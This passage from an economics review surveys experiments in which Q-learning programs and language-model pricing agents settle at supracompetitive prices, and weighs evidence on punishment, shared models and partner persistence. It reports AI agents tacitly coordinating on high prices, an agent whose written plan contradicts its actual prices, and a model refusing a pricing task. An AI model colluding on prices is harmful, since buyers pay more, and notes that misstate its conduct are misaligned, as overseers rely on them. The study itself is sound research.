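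The reply makes a good case that the original programs had learned to deter each other, because their high prices disappear when deterrence is impossible. It doesn't show that they understood what they were doing. Epivent and Lambin pointed out that the programs also punish a rival that raises its price. Grim trigger does this too, since it punishes any departure, but Calvano and colleagues concede that it is puzzling for programs to learn to punish price rises by trial and error.

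Q-learning can therefore produce both kinds of high price, and which one appears seems to depend mostly on how much the programs explore. In the founding experiment's main set-up, the programs still chose prices at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods. A firm losing real sales to those random prices would probably stop exploring much earlier, which would make its program more prone to the spurious kind.

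### What happens when partners change

Both explanations imply that it matters whether two programs keep meeting. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) tested this directly in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, registering their hypotheses before the main runs. Four agents played in 16 parallel copies of the test market for 8,000 rounds. In half the runs, each agent kept the same partner throughout. In the other half, the researchers reshuffled the pairs at random intervals averaging about 50 rounds. They also varied whether agents could see their rival's prices and whether agents could send short messages.

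Each agent combined a small language model with a Q-learning table, but the table set the price because the researchers gave it so much weight that the language model could never change the table's top choice. The messages were also useless. In a check on one set of runs, the sender wrote the same sentence whatever happened in the market. The main experiment is therefore about Q-learning.

Keeping the same partner raised Δ, averaged over training, by 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the difference was positive in all 20 pairs of runs. A plain Q-learning program without a language model showed a similar effect in all 25 further sets of runs. The prices the agents settled on rose by less, about 17% of the distance between the competitive and the monopoly price.

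Theory also predicts more cooperation between lasting partners, because a cheated partner can retaliate. But the effect was just as large where agents could not see their rival's prices. In those runs, a rival's price cut changes nothing in the agent's table, so the agent cannot respond to it, let alone retaliate. Lasting partners still averaged a Δ of 0.53 and a price of 1.66, against 0.23 and 1.58 for reshuffled agents. Random pricing would give a Δ of 0.38. Most of these resting points are not equilibria, because an agent could have raised its profit immediately by cutting its price, without drawing a response.

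The effect of keeping a partner differed more between hidden and visible prices as training went on. At the end of training, keeping a partner raised Δ by 0.52 where prices were hidden. Where prices were visible, the estimate was 0.15, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.46, so there may have been no lasting effect. With visible prices, much of the average effect came from how quickly prices rose. The researchers chose to split the results this way after seeing the data, so the split is weaker evidence than the overall result.

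### Punishment or an ordinary response?

Arslan and colleagues also found a flaw in the forced-deviation test. When a rival cuts its price, even a firm that cares only about current profit often gains by cutting its own. In the test market, the most profitable reply to a price of 1.70 is 1.57, and the most profitable reply to 1.60 is 1.53. If a rival cut its price from 1.70 to 1.60, a firm that always chose the most profitable reply for the current period would therefore lower its own price by 0.04, without intending to punish the rival.

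To correct for this, the researchers ran each trained pair twice from its resting point, once undisturbed and once after forcing one firm's price well below its rival's. They measured how much lower the rival's price was in the second run over the next 25 rounds. From that, they subtracted how far a firm facing the same prices would have dropped its own if it always chose the most profitable price for the current round.

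For example, a rival playing grim trigger responds to a price cut by lowering its own price from 1.92 to 1.47, a drop of 0.45. A firm that only made the best current reply to its rival's price would charge 1.66 when the rival charged 1.92, and 1.47 once the rival had settled at 1.47, a drop of 0.19. The correction subtracts this 0.19 and counts the remaining 0.26 as punishment.

In three of the four set-ups with visible prices, ordinary best replies accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent punishment, counting only cases where the rival could detect the cut. In the fourth, they accounted for more than all of it. After subtracting these replies, the experiment could not establish whether lasting partners punish more than reshuffled ones. The estimate was positive, but the interval included zero, and the test had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the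 researchers cared about. The subtraction can also hide some real punishment, because a rival that punishes keeps the other firm's price low, which increases the amount subtracted.

The flaw weakens the founding experiment's evidence but does not overturn it. When one program cut its price slightly, from 1.78 to 1.74, the other dropped its price to about 1.54, below the roughly 1.59 that would have maximized its immediate profit against 1.74. More importantly, the initial cut was almost never profitable, which is enough to deter a patient firm, whatever the response is called.

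### Was it spontaneous coupling?

Spontaneous coupling would produce higher prices even when punishment is impossible. Arslan and colleagues tested this explanation by running the plain Q-learning program again, writing down their predictions in advance. With only two agents, reshuffling always returns the same partner, and the effect disappeared. It also disappeared, and even reversed slightly, with programs that update all their entries at once. Compared with full reshuffling, one permanent partner raised Δ by 0.23, whereas about three raised it by only 0.05. The number of partners seems to matter more than how long each pairing lasts.

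Other results fit the coupling explanation less well. If coupling were the cause, partners' tables should grow more alike than strangers' tables. They did, but where prices were hidden, about half of the similarity also appeared between programs that had never met. About half of the predictions were in the right direction. Many of the results also fit a simpler explanation, that an agent with several partners may learn a reply to their average behaviour, which is more competitive. Coupling is a plausible cause of the effect, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

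The researchers then replaced the trained agents with ordinary language models, which received their last 30 rounds as text. When the text left out the rival's price, keeping the same partner rather than reshuffling partners raised Δ by 0.38 for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and by 0.55 for one with 14 billion. The smaller model's result was replicated. But its Δ with a lasting partner was only 0.46 to 0.48, not far above the level for random pricing, so most of the difference came from low prices among the reshuffled agents. About half of the difference disappeared when those agents saw only their earlier rounds with the current partner.

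These models could also have worked out the rival's price from their own sales, so punishment was possible in principle. When the text did show the rival's price, the effect for the smaller Qwen model was 0.22 in one set of runs and 0.01 in another. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices whether or not they kept their partner. All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the trials used one prompt, so the results are weak evidence about the agents a firm would deploy now.

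### Deep reinforcement learning

*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) found that more advanced programs mostly colluded less than simple ones. It compared the Q-learning table with two methods that use neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the table's entries with a network instead of storing each one, and learns from randomly drawn past experiences. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) directly adjusts the probability of each price, in small steps. Two copies of the same program competed in each of three markets, and the table below shows their approximate average Δ.

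| Market | PPO | DQN | Q-learning table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test market | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Identical products | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.34 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Deng and colleagues suggest that tabular Q-learning colludes more readily because it updates after every period, so it can settle into a run of high prices. A DQN learns from its past experiences in shuffled order, which breaks up such runs. They did not isolate this cause, and their results do not extend to every advanced method. In 2023 Kevin Frick reported that actor-critic programs, which learn a pricing policy and an estimate of future profit together, reach genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning.

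In the same study, Q-learning programs that remembered only their own last one or two prices ended near the competitive price, while those that remembered three charged more. Arslan and colleagues found much higher prices among agents that kept the same partner but could not see each other. Exploration may explain part of the difference, because the agents in Arslan's study chose at random less than 1% of the time after 6,000 rounds.

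### Would a firm choose a program that colludes?

In nearly all of these simulations, the researcher gives both firms the same program. *Artificial Collusion* objects that real firms would choose their own algorithms. The choice can greatly affect what each firm earns. When Deng and colleagues set a new PPO or DQN program against a trained Q-learning table, the new program settled at a price of about 1.60 while the table stayed near 1.80. The new program mostly earned more than half of the monopoly profit (a Δ above 1), and the table earned about as much as under competition. The table was at a disadvantage because the researchers had frozen it, so it could not adapt.

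*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) treats firms' choice of program as a game. The researchers trained 1,000 Q-learning programs in pairs and sorted them into three groups. The first group colluded little, the second colluded with its training partners but was easy to exploit, and the third colluded and held up well against an opponent that played the best reply. Each firm had ten options, each combining a learning rate with either one of these groups or an untrained program. The chosen programs, which had not trained together, then played for 10,000 periods, or about three months at one price change every 15 minutes. The researchers looked for pairs of choices where neither firm would want to change its own.

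When both firms had a unit cost of 1, collusion survived. In one equilibrium, both chose an exploitable colluding program with a high learning rate, and Δ was about 0.7. In another, the firms mixed this program with the more robust colluding programs, and Δ was about 0.5. The high learning rate protects the exploitable program by letting it quickly stop cooperating with an opponent that exploits it.

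The result depended on costs. When both firms had a cost of 0.8, the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomized its choice had both choosing programs that collude little and learn slowly. When one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion broke down. The lower-cost firm could profit from undercutting, so it nearly always chose a slow-learning program that colludes little, and the other firm tried to protect itself. In the founding experiment, two identically configured programs had kept Δ at 0.76 with a much larger difference in costs. That high Δ seems to depend on firms using matching programs. Shorter games and more pessimistic starting entries also reduced collusion.

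Luo and colleagues ran a smaller version with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, four possible prices and 50 rounds. The firms chose among six combinations of instructions and records of earlier play. Two of these were equilibria, and both produced near-monopoly profits. In both, the prompt included a record of play against an opponent that cooperated but punished cheating. With no record and no strategic advice, the model charged the competitive price unless the game started at high prices.

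These equilibria depend on the options available and on each firm knowing its rival's costs. In the Q-learning version, firms could choose only Q-learning tables. A firm that could also choose a deep reinforcement learner might prefer one, because such programs did well against a fixed table, and the high prices might not last.

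## Why do language-model agents set high prices?

Agents built on language models can settle at high prices in about ten periods, whereas Q-learning programs took hundreds of thousands. The table shows the first nine periods of a sample run from Fish and colleagues, in which two agents set prices in the standard test market. The competitive price in that market is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

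| Period | Agent's price | Rival's price | Agent's sales | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 88.1 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.5 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 74.8 | 48.6 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 21.5 | 24.8 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.9 | 31.3 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.2 | 33.4 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.8 | 32.7 |

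The two agents began with prices far apart, one near the competitive price and the other at almost twice the monopoly price. Their prices then converged, and by period 9 both charged 1.80, which gives a profit gain Δ of about 0.9. So neither agent had to raise its price alone while its rival charged the competitive price, a step that theory treats as risky.

The agent's notes don't match what it did. Its plan for period 10 was to "continue" charging 0.25 to 0.50 less than its rival, but it had charged more in periods 6 and 7 and the same in periods 8 and 9. Much of the evidence on why these agents keep prices high comes from such notes, so it warrants some caution.

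### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-4 (version 0613), which they chose after testing five models, each as the only seller. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once because its advice might "take advantage of consumers". In further runs, GPT-4 agents that kept notes found the monopoly price 12 times out of 12, compared with 6 out of 12 when the researchers erased the notes every period.

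The test makes it less likely that high prices in the two-firm market come from incompetence, as some did in Q-learning simulations. Incompetence is still possible, because finding the best price is harder when a rival keeps changing its own.

The researchers then compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. They differed in what came next:

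- **The profit prompt (P1)** added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- **The sales prompt (P2)** added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". It also allowed risky or aggressive experiments, and told the agent to settle on a strategy only once it was confident.

Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars, and neither revealed that the rival was also a program.

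For each prompt, the researchers ran 21 markets of 300 periods in which both firms used that prompt, and measured prices and profits over the last 50 periods. Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69 and Δ was 0.55. The profit prompt led to clearly higher prices, which exceeded the monopoly price in some runs, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

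The prompts differ in several phrases, so the experiment doesn't show which one made the difference. Fish and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that only agents with the sales prompt knew that a lower price sells more. They asked new agents whether this was true, 20 times with each prompt, and every answer was yes. Agents with the profit prompt therefore knew it too, but their prompt didn't remind them to use it. Small changes in wording had a similar effect on bids when the researchers tested the agents in auctions.

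### Other rivals, goals and models

The prices stayed high when demand shifted randomly and when the two products differed in quality. In a 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues reported that prices also stayed high when a language-model agent competed against a Q-learning program.

When one firm used the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt, both again charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the profit prompt charged more than its rival, though less than it did against a copy of itself, and earned less than its rival. A rival can therefore undercut an agent that keeps its price high, as happened to some of the Q-learning programs that Luo and colleagues let firms choose from. But a firm wouldn't necessarily switch to the sales prompt, because two firms with the profit prompt earn nearly the monopoly profit, and undercutting would have to earn it more than that.

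Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient by changing the goal in the sales prompt to profit over many periods and adding that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". The average price in 12 runs was 1.685, compared with 1.689 before the change. They count this as more evidence that the high prices are robust. But it is a weak test of the theory, because any agent with a discount factor δ below 1 prefers profit sooner, and a δ of only 0.17 is enough to sustain a price of 1.70 in this market.

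In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit-prompt experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

| Agents at both firms | Runs | Average price | Average profit per firm | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sales prompt | 21 | 1.689 | 28.6 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt with discounting | 12 | 1.685 | 28.3 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 21 | 1.79 | 27.2 | 0.43 |

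GPT-5.2 charged buyers well above the competitive price but profited less than one would expect. Two firms that both charged a steady 1.79 would each earn 32.5, a Δ of 0.89. The agents earned much less, so their prices must have varied widely between the two firms, over time or from run to run. The older GPT-4, given the same prompt, had come closer to the monopoly profit. In a follow-up paper, Fish and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models also charged more than the competitive price, to varying degrees.

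How a firm connects the model to its market may matter more than which model it picks. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares different deployments. Agents like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high even where the products were identical and the cheapest seller won every buyer. Another agent kept a probability distribution over prices and gradually shifted it towards those that had recently been profitable. Each failed attempt at a high price moved the distribution down, and copies of this agent drifted towards the competitive price when they played each other. Agents often identified high prices as profitable in their written reasoning, but the deployments differed in how stably the agents could coordinate on them.

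### Are the agents avoiding price wars?

Fish and colleagues argue that their agents keep prices high partly because they expect a price cut to start a price war. They first looked for evidence in the plans the agents wrote during the 42 main runs. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, or about one in 370, mention a price war.

The researchers converted each of these 239 sentences into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and checked whether it was closer to phrases such as "avoid a price war" or to phrases such as "start a price war". They found that 221 were closer to the phrases about avoiding one. About 60% of those 221 came from runs with the profit prompt, which also had the higher prices.

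That is a correlation across two prompts, and it rests on a tiny part of the text. The discounting runs weaken it further. Plans from those runs were 1.8 times as likely as ordinary sales-prompt plans to express concern about price wars, yet prices were almost the same. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future at all, even to play it down, made the model give it more attention, which cancelled out the instruction to be impatient. Another possibility is that the amount of writing about price wars is a poor guide to prices.

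The rest of the text fits the price difference better. When the researchers grouped all the sentences by meaning, the sales prompt's largest surplus over the profit prompt was in sentences about undercutting the competitor, while the profit prompt's largest surplus was in sentences about keeping prices within a profitable range. Fish and colleagues compare this with a study by Han, Huffman and Liu (2024), in which human managers with strong cognitive skills favoured high prices and those with weaker skills favoured undercutting.

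**Changing the plan.** Researchers can rerun a software agent's past decisions, so Fish and colleagues could test whether an agent's written plan affects its prices. They went back to periods 2 to 13 of every run, replaced the agent's plan with one of three sentences about price wars, erased its other notes and had it set the price again. One of the sentences began, "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war". Over 3,024 trials, the new prices were on average 0.039 higher than the original ones, with a rise of 0.058 in runs with the sales prompt and 0.020 in runs with the profit prompt. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038.

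This method, which the researchers call implantation, shows that the plan's content affects the next price. The missing notes can't explain the results, because the researchers erased them in both versions and prices moved in opposite directions.

It is harder to tell whether the agents respond to the prospect of retaliation, because the implanted sentences combine a reason, the price war, with an instruction not to cut the price much. The instruction might work just as well without the reason. The trials also cover only single prices early in a run, while the high prices lasted for hundreds of periods. The effect is small compared with the gap of 0.22 between the average price under the sales prompt and the lower competitive price, although small effects could build up from one period to the next.

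Fish and colleagues take the smaller rise under the profit prompt as a sign that those agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. The agents may simply have had less room to raise their prices.

**Responses to the rival.** A regression on periods 101 to 300 measures how an agent's price depends on what both firms charged in the period before:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + κ × rival's last price

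A positive κ means that an agent follows its rival's price down and up, and a positive γ means that the response fades over several periods instead of ending at once. With the profit prompt, κ was 0.10 and γ was 0.48. With the sales prompt, they were 0.02 and 0.28. Fish and colleagues describe these results as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme that is steeper under the profit prompt, which led to higher prices.

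The estimated punishment is too mild to deter a price cut, though. If both firms charge 1.80, the most profitable one-period cut for either firm is to 1.61. According to the estimates for the profit prompt, the other firm then charges about 0.02 less in the next period, 0.01 less in the one after that, and so on. The firm that cut its price gains 3.7 immediately and loses only about 2.0 in total from the later responses.

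The response is also smaller than ordinary competition would produce. After one agent cuts its price from 1.70 to 1.60, the regression implies that its rival's price falls by 0.01 in the next period and 0.02 in total, while the most profitable immediate reply would be a cut of 0.04. A forced-deviation test could show whether a large, deliberate cut provokes a stronger reaction than the everyday price movements in the data. On the current evidence, if these agents avoid cutting prices because they expect retaliation, they seem to expect more of it than they would get.

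An exaggerated expectation of price wars could come from text about markets rather than from experience in the market the agent is in, but nobody has shown its source. Avoiding price wars need not reflect loss aversion, since a firm that weighs gains and losses equally also has reason to avoid them. Fish and colleagues leave open what in a model's training causes the expectation, because computer scientists can't yet reliably trace a model's behaviour to particular training documents. They think it plausible that public writing on antitrust contributes, including papers like their own. If so, each new case against algorithmic collusion could make later models slightly more inclined to collude.

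### Rivals that consult the same model

In most of these experiments, both firms used the same model. Rivals in real markets may also share a model, because a few providers supply most of them. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows mathematically how this alone could raise prices, even if the firms don't expect retaliation.

In their model, two sellers repeatedly ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and follow its advice. The profits depend on a number r between 1 and 2, which measures how attractive high prices are. If both charge the high price, each earns 2r, and if both charge the low price, each earns 2. If they differ, the high-price seller earns r and the low-price seller 2 + r. For r = 1.5, the seller in the row earns:

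| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma again. The low price earns 0.5 more whatever the rival does.

Two parameters describe the language model. The propensity θ is the probability that it leans towards the high price in a given round, and this leaning is the same for both sellers. The output fidelity ρ is the probability that a seller's advice matches the leaning, with mismatches occurring independently for each seller. At ρ = 1 both sellers always get the same advice, and at ρ = 0.5 each is equally likely to be advised either price, regardless of what the other is told. A seller can raise ρ by reducing the randomness of the model's answers, and lowers it by sometimes ignoring the advice.

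The provider periodically retrains the model on the sellers' prices and profits. θ rises if sellers who charged the high price earned more on average than those who charged the low price, and falls otherwise.

Take θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. The two sellers then receive the same advice 74.5% of the time, so the average profits are

high price: 0.745 × 3 + 0.255 × 1.5 = 2.62
low price: 0.745 × 2 + 0.255 × 3.5 = 2.38

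The high price looks better, so θ rises. At ρ = 0.7 the sellers agree only 58% of the time. The averages become 2.37 for the high price and 2.63 for the low one, so θ falls.

The comparison at ρ = 0.85 is misleading because each seller would still have earned 0.5 more by charging the low price. Sellers who charged the high price did better only because their rivals had usually received the same advice. Spontaneous coupling between Q-learning programs arises from much the same error.

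Cao and Hu derive the fidelity above which high prices can last:

ρ* = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r) ÷ r))

This threshold is 0.91 for r = 1.2, 0.79 for r = 1.5 and 0.67 for r = 1.8, so the more attractive high prices are, the less fidelity they require. Below the threshold, θ falls to zero wherever it starts. Above it, θ settles at one of two stable values, depending on where it starts. At r = 1.5 and ρ = 0.85, a model that starts with θ below 0.154 ends up leaning towards the low price all the time, while one that starts above 0.154 ends up at θ = 0.846. In the second case, both sellers charge the high price in 61% of rounds, and only one does in about a quarter.

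θ stops short of 1 because of the mismatches. Once the model nearly always leans towards the high price, a seller who receives low-price advice is usually undercutting a rival with a high price, and earns 3.5. With perfect fidelity there are no mismatches, and θ climbs to 1 from any starting point above zero.

This result assumes that the provider retrains on a very large amount of data. With less data, chance can push θ across the boundary. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each of several retraining intervals, starting from θ = 0.5. The high-price outcome occurred in 15% of runs when the provider retrained the model after every round, 70% when it retrained after every 4 rounds, 95% after every 16 and 100% after every 64. Providers release major updates only every 6 to 12 months, so Cao and Hu expect chance to do little to prevent high prices in practice.

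The error in the learning rule is a convincing explanation of how prices could become high, but it is unclear whether the conditions for it exist. Providers would have to train on sellers' prices and on some sign of their profits. Cao and Hu point to Google and Anthropic, which use users' conversations for training by default, and to xAI, which pays developers to share theirs. The Google and Anthropic defaults apply to consumer products, however, and a firm's pricing system may share no data. The starting value of θ is also unknown. Cao and Hu argue that it is probably high, citing an experiment by Robinson and Burden (2025) in which language models cooperated 98% of the time when a game was presented as a real business scenario and 37% when it was presented as an imaginary one. But cooperation in such a game is only loosely related to the price a model would recommend to a seller.

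Cao and Hu's sellers also don't send the model any market history, whereas Fish and colleagues' agents do. Retraining can't explain the high prices that Fish and colleagues' agents set, because the providers did not train on their queries. Sharing a model did not guarantee similar opening prices, since the two agents in the sample run opened at 1.50 and 3.75.

Similar algorithms may harm buyers even without retraining. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that set a separate price for each customer. If the firms train on similar data or build on similar models, their predictions become correlated, and more correlation leaves consumers worse off.

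Cao and Hu revised their paper in June 2026 as *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, adding that the market moves towards competition if sellers use different providers, receive noisier advice or follow it less often. The change of title makes sense because no seller in the model punishes a rival or fears punishment, so the high prices are not tacit collusion in the narrower sense.

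## Which predictions hold for language-model agents, and which fail?

In the theory of repeated games, patient firms can sustain either high or low prices, so the price level alone is a poor test of the theory. A better test is to change one condition at a time, such as the agents' patience or the number of firms, and check whether prices move in the predicted direction.

### Patience

Keppo and colleagues did this in the standard test market, mostly with an open DeepSeek model of 32 billion parameters. The prompt gave each agent its cost, its discount factor δ and the last 100 periods of history, but not the demand formula. They set δ at 0.95 for a patient agent and at 0 for a short-sighted one. They ran each condition ten times, and each run ended once the agents' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods or 1,000 periods had passed. They then ran four of the conditions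 five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The percentages are increases over the competitive price of 1.47.

| Two agents | Price, DeepSeek | Price, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 (+22%) | 2.31 (+57%) |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 (0%) | 1.05 (−29%) |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 (+10%) | 2.00 (+36%) |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's prices | 1.58 (+7%) | 2.09 (+42%) |
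| Both patient, a large model and a small one | 1.78 (+21%) | – |
| A patient agent and a fixed Q-learning program | 1.51 (+2%) | – |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 (+8%) | – |

The DeepSeek agents in the first two rows behaved as the theory predicts. The effect is much clearer than the one Fish and colleagues found when they told GPT-4 to prefer early profit, probably because a δ of 0 rules out any concern for the future. But firms need a δ of only 0.26 to sustain a price of 1.80, and these runs, which compare the extremes of 0 and 0.95, can't show whether the agents' behaviour changes near that point. The agents may have competed at a δ of 0 simply because they learned from textbooks that short-sighted sellers do.

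*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested more values of δ, from 0.1 through 0.5 to 0.99, in a game where agents repeatedly chose whether to give up some of their own payoff to help another agent. Here too, most models cooperated more when δ was higher, and the pattern was strongest among models that reason before answering.

GPT-5 mini responded even more strongly to patience, but its prices make little sense for a seller. When two short-sighted agents charge 1.05, each earns about 2 with 100 buyers, compared with 22 at the competitive price. When two patient agents charge 2.31, each earns about 24, hardly more than under competition, because so many buyers leave the market. When the researchers told patient GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell to 1.04, again close to cost. A profit-seeking agent would have charged about 1.47, whether it was short-sighted or had been told to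 avoid collusion. The model seems to have treated both "short-sighted" and "don't collude" as requests for very low prices.

**Unequal patience.** A firm with a δ of 0 places no value on future profits, so it has no reason to refrain from undercutting its rival. A patient firm paired with one should therefore charge no more than 1.47. The DeepSeek pair averaged 1.62, which is well below the 1.80 of two patient agents, as predicted, but also well above the predicted limit.

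The gap doesn't require collusion. Suppose the short-sighted agent always picks the most profitable reply to the price it last saw. If the patient agent holds its price at about 1.64, the short-sighted agent charges 1.55, and both earn more than they would at 1.47. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the short-sighted one 1.60. A patient seller can therefore get a short-sighted one to raise its price without threatening it. The grim-trigger calculation leaves out this possibility.

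### What the agents can see

When only one DeepSeek agent could see its rival's prices, prices were 7% above the competitive level instead of 22%. In the run that Keppo and colleagues examined, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled at 1.60. The other tried a higher price, got no response, and then undercut its rival at 1.55, as theory predicts for a firm that can cheat undetected.

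*How language model agents reshape price competition* examines which part of a deployment matters by comparing the two agents from the last section. The first, like that of Fish and colleagues, sees the raw history of both firms' prices and chooses one price every period. The second sees only a summary of its own results, gives a probability for each price, and updates those probabilities every 25 or 50 periods. In a market with identical products, buyers received 15% of the total gains from trade when both firms used the first kind of agent and 95% when both used the second.

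The two agents differ in several ways, so the researchers changed the features separately in the standard test market, with five runs for each change. What the agent saw affected prices much more than the form of its answer. An agent that returned probabilities instead of a single price still charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between the agent's price and the competitive price, and so did replacing the raw history with a summary. Doing both reduced the gap further. With all the changes together, including less frequent updates, prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

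The agents' notes changed in the same way. With raw histories and visible prices, 96–99% of notes discussed the rival, for example by mentioning price wars, compared with 3–6% with summaries and hidden prices. An agent that sees only which prices have been profitable treats pricing more like a search for the best price on a list.

The researchers also fitted a simple formula to the second agent's updates, in which the agent keeps most of its previous probabilities, favours prices that were recently profitable, and is reluctant to try prices above its current range. The formula matched the agent's final prices more closely than the alternatives they tried. In the formula, the downward drift comes mostly from the reluctance to go higher, and hardly at all from a penalty for prices that failed.

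### The number of firms

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient DeepSeek agents, and reported price rises of 36%, 11% and 3%. They measured all three rises against 1.47, the competitive price for two firms, although the competitive price falls as firms enter. The table also compares the prices with each market's own benchmarks.

| Agents | Average price | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over the market's own competitive price | Share of the way to the monopoly price | Periods until prices settled |
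|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 73% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 42% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 26% | not within 1,000 |

In the corrected figures, five agents still charged 15% more than they would under competition. That may be too low, because where prices never settled, Keppo and colleagues report the lowest price in the final period instead of an average.

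Three agents charged higher prices than two agents did on both measures, which the theory doesn't predict. The three agents' price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three firms, but it is also a round number, so agents drawn to round numbers would have reached it by coincidence. In the notes, one of the three justified the price by pointing out that its competitors charged the same.

Prices fell and took longer to settle as the number of firms rose from three to five, as expected. As with Q-learning, the critical discount factor doesn't explain the fall, because it stays far below the agents' 0.95 even with five firms. Finding a common price without talking is probably harder with more agents. But in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, three agents with raw histories went through repeated price cuts and recoveries, while four such agents held the highest allowed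 price from period 74 onwards. These were single runs, so they show only that a fourth firm need not lower prices.

### Standard learners, and the anchor that others harvest

High prices are hard to sustain in the market with identical products, because the cheapest seller wins every buyer. The researchers first tested seven standard learning algorithms there, in every pairing, for ten million periods. Prices ended near cost in nearly all pairings, including 20 of the 21 without an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB always tries the price with the most optimistic estimate. When two copies of it competed, prices stayed near the top of the range.

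The algorithms that learn only from their own profits typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to reach competitive prices, and a language model can exploit them in the meantime. Over 2,000 periods, the agent that works from summaries took 71–72% of the combined profit against four such algorithms, mostly by undercutting them. A firm might therefore adopt a language-model agent because it competes well, even if it later faces a rival with a similar agent and both keep prices high. The advantage disappears against faster learners. One algorithm that uses its rival's observed prices kept its own price just below that of an agent with raw histories and took 71% of the profit.

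When the researchers paired two different language-model agents, they often saw one hold a high price while the other sold just below it, a pattern they call anchor-and-harvest. In one run, where competitive prices were below about 0.13, an agent with raw histories charged the ceiling price of 0.36 in each of the last 100 periods. Its rival matched that price two thirds of the time and otherwise went one step lower and won the whole market, so it earned 66% of the total profit.

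When the second agent could not see its rival's price, prices moved in cycles. The anchoring agent occasionally undercut its rival to win back customers, then returned to its high price, and the other agent followed it up and down. Hiding the price lowered the average here too, from 0.36 to 0.26, but that was still about twice the top of the competitive range.

Language models may coordinate less easily with Q-learning programs. In the runs by Keppo and colleagues, the prices set by such pairs never settled and remained close to the competitive price. The researchers suggest that a Q-learning program can't interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. A simpler possible reason is that each Q-learning program had trained against another one, and Calvano and colleagues found that such programs collude much less with a partner they did not train with. However, Fish and colleagues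 reported high prices when a language model met a Q-learning program, so the question remains open.

### Who leads, who undercuts and who earns

Firms are likely to buy their agents from different providers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, therefore mixed four models in a four-firm version of the test market: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each was its provider's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods per run. With four firms, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

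| Models at the four firms | Average price | Profit gain Δ | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

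A low Δ does not prove that a market is competitive. In the GPT markets, prices drifted above the monopoly level, so the firms earned little and buyers paid more than a cartel would have charged.

Gemini agents set the highest prices, both at the start and after prices settled. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, whatever the market. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly froze. Markets with two Gemini firms and two Claude or DeepSeek firms had a higher Δ than the average of the two single-model markets, but their average prices were slightly lower, mainly because fewer runs got stuck far above the monopoly price. In the first 30 periods, DeepSeek agents responded to almost two thirds of new undercuts by cutting their own prices. GPT agents never stopped changing their prices, so two GPT firms were enough to keep nearly any market from settling.

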